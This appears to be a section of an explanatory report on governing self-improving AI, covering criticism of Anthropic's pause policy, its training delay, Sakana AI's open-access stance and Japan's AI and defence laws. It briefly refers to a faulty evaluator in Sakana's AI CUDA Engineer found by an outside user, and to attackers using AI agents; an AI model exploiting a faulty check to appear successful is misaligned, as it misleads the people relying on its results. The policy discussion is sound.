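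Anthropic has both warned about self-improving AI and worked to build it. In November 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement accusing the company of racing to be first with the technology it warns against. The organizers also criticize Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The usual argument against pausing alone is that a less careful rival may take the lead. Critics can reply that every company can make this argument, so none ever stops.

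On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This affects self-improvement directly by delaying each model's first work on a successor. The training delay may have little effect. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate covers only time, so the delay could be more useful if Anthropic uses it to fix serious weaknesses.

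Sakana AI proposes wider access in response to the risks of a race. It wants self-improvement to become "a public good rather than a winner-take-all asset". Wider access could keep a few companies or countries from controlling the technology. It would also let more researchers look for faults, as an outside user did with the AI CUDA Engineer.

The case against wider access is that it also gives the technology to people who will ignore the safeguards, and nobody can recall a method once it is public. Sakana AI itself points out that attackers now use AI agents to break into many targets at once, and it cites a 263% rise in reports of new software flaws between 2020 and 2025. AI may explain only part of that rise. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, but an attacker needs only one that they missed.

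The lab's bet on modest computing power makes this dispute more important. An agreement to slow down would be more practical if self-improvement needed enormous data centres, because only a few companies would have to agree and governments would know where to check. If Sakana AI shows that modest computers are enough, the benefits would spread, but an agreement would have to cover many more laboratories and would be much harder to enforce.

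Reporting that an evaluator was faulty helps other laboratories avoid the same mistake and gives attackers little they can use. Publishing a complete system that improves its own hacking skills would be much harder to defend. The lab's promise to publish openly does not distinguish between the two, although the Security Research Group's interim principles begin to do so.

### What Japanese law requires

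Japan's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025, mostly encourages research and use. As passed, it calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to investigate harmful cases and give guidance. It sets no penalties and does not require a laboratory to get approval before training a model or running a self-improvement loop. Privacy, copyright and other ordinary laws still apply.

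Some of Sakana AI's customers face more specific expectations. According to Sakana AI, Japan's financial regulators have asked institutions to involve top management in responding to software flaws that AI helps to find. A government programme also asks software vendors to build in security from the design stage. These requests concern secure software and do not set limits on self-improvement.

Defence work has the firmest rules. Sakana AI established a subsidiary for it, Sakana Defense, on 27 November 2026. In its defence policy, Sakana AI rules out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the whole group, and says it uses technical design and contracts to prevent the autonomous use of lethal force. The policy also relies on several parts of Japanese law:

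- Article 9 of the constitution renounces war, and Japan's defence policy limits force to the minimum needed for self-defence.
- The Self-Defense Forces Act restricts when the country's forces may use weapons.
- The Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology govern exports, including their destination and intended use.

The company cites missions to protect the equipment of American and other allied forces as evidence that legal restraint works. Japan's forces have carried out these missions every year since 2017 without using weapons to harm anyone. That record is little evidence of how the law would handle a mistake by an AI system.

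The company says it does not need to "reinvent the wheel" in defence because it can rely on these laws. The AI Promotion Act sets no comparable limits on self-improvement, so for now the main safeguards are the ones the lab chooses to build.
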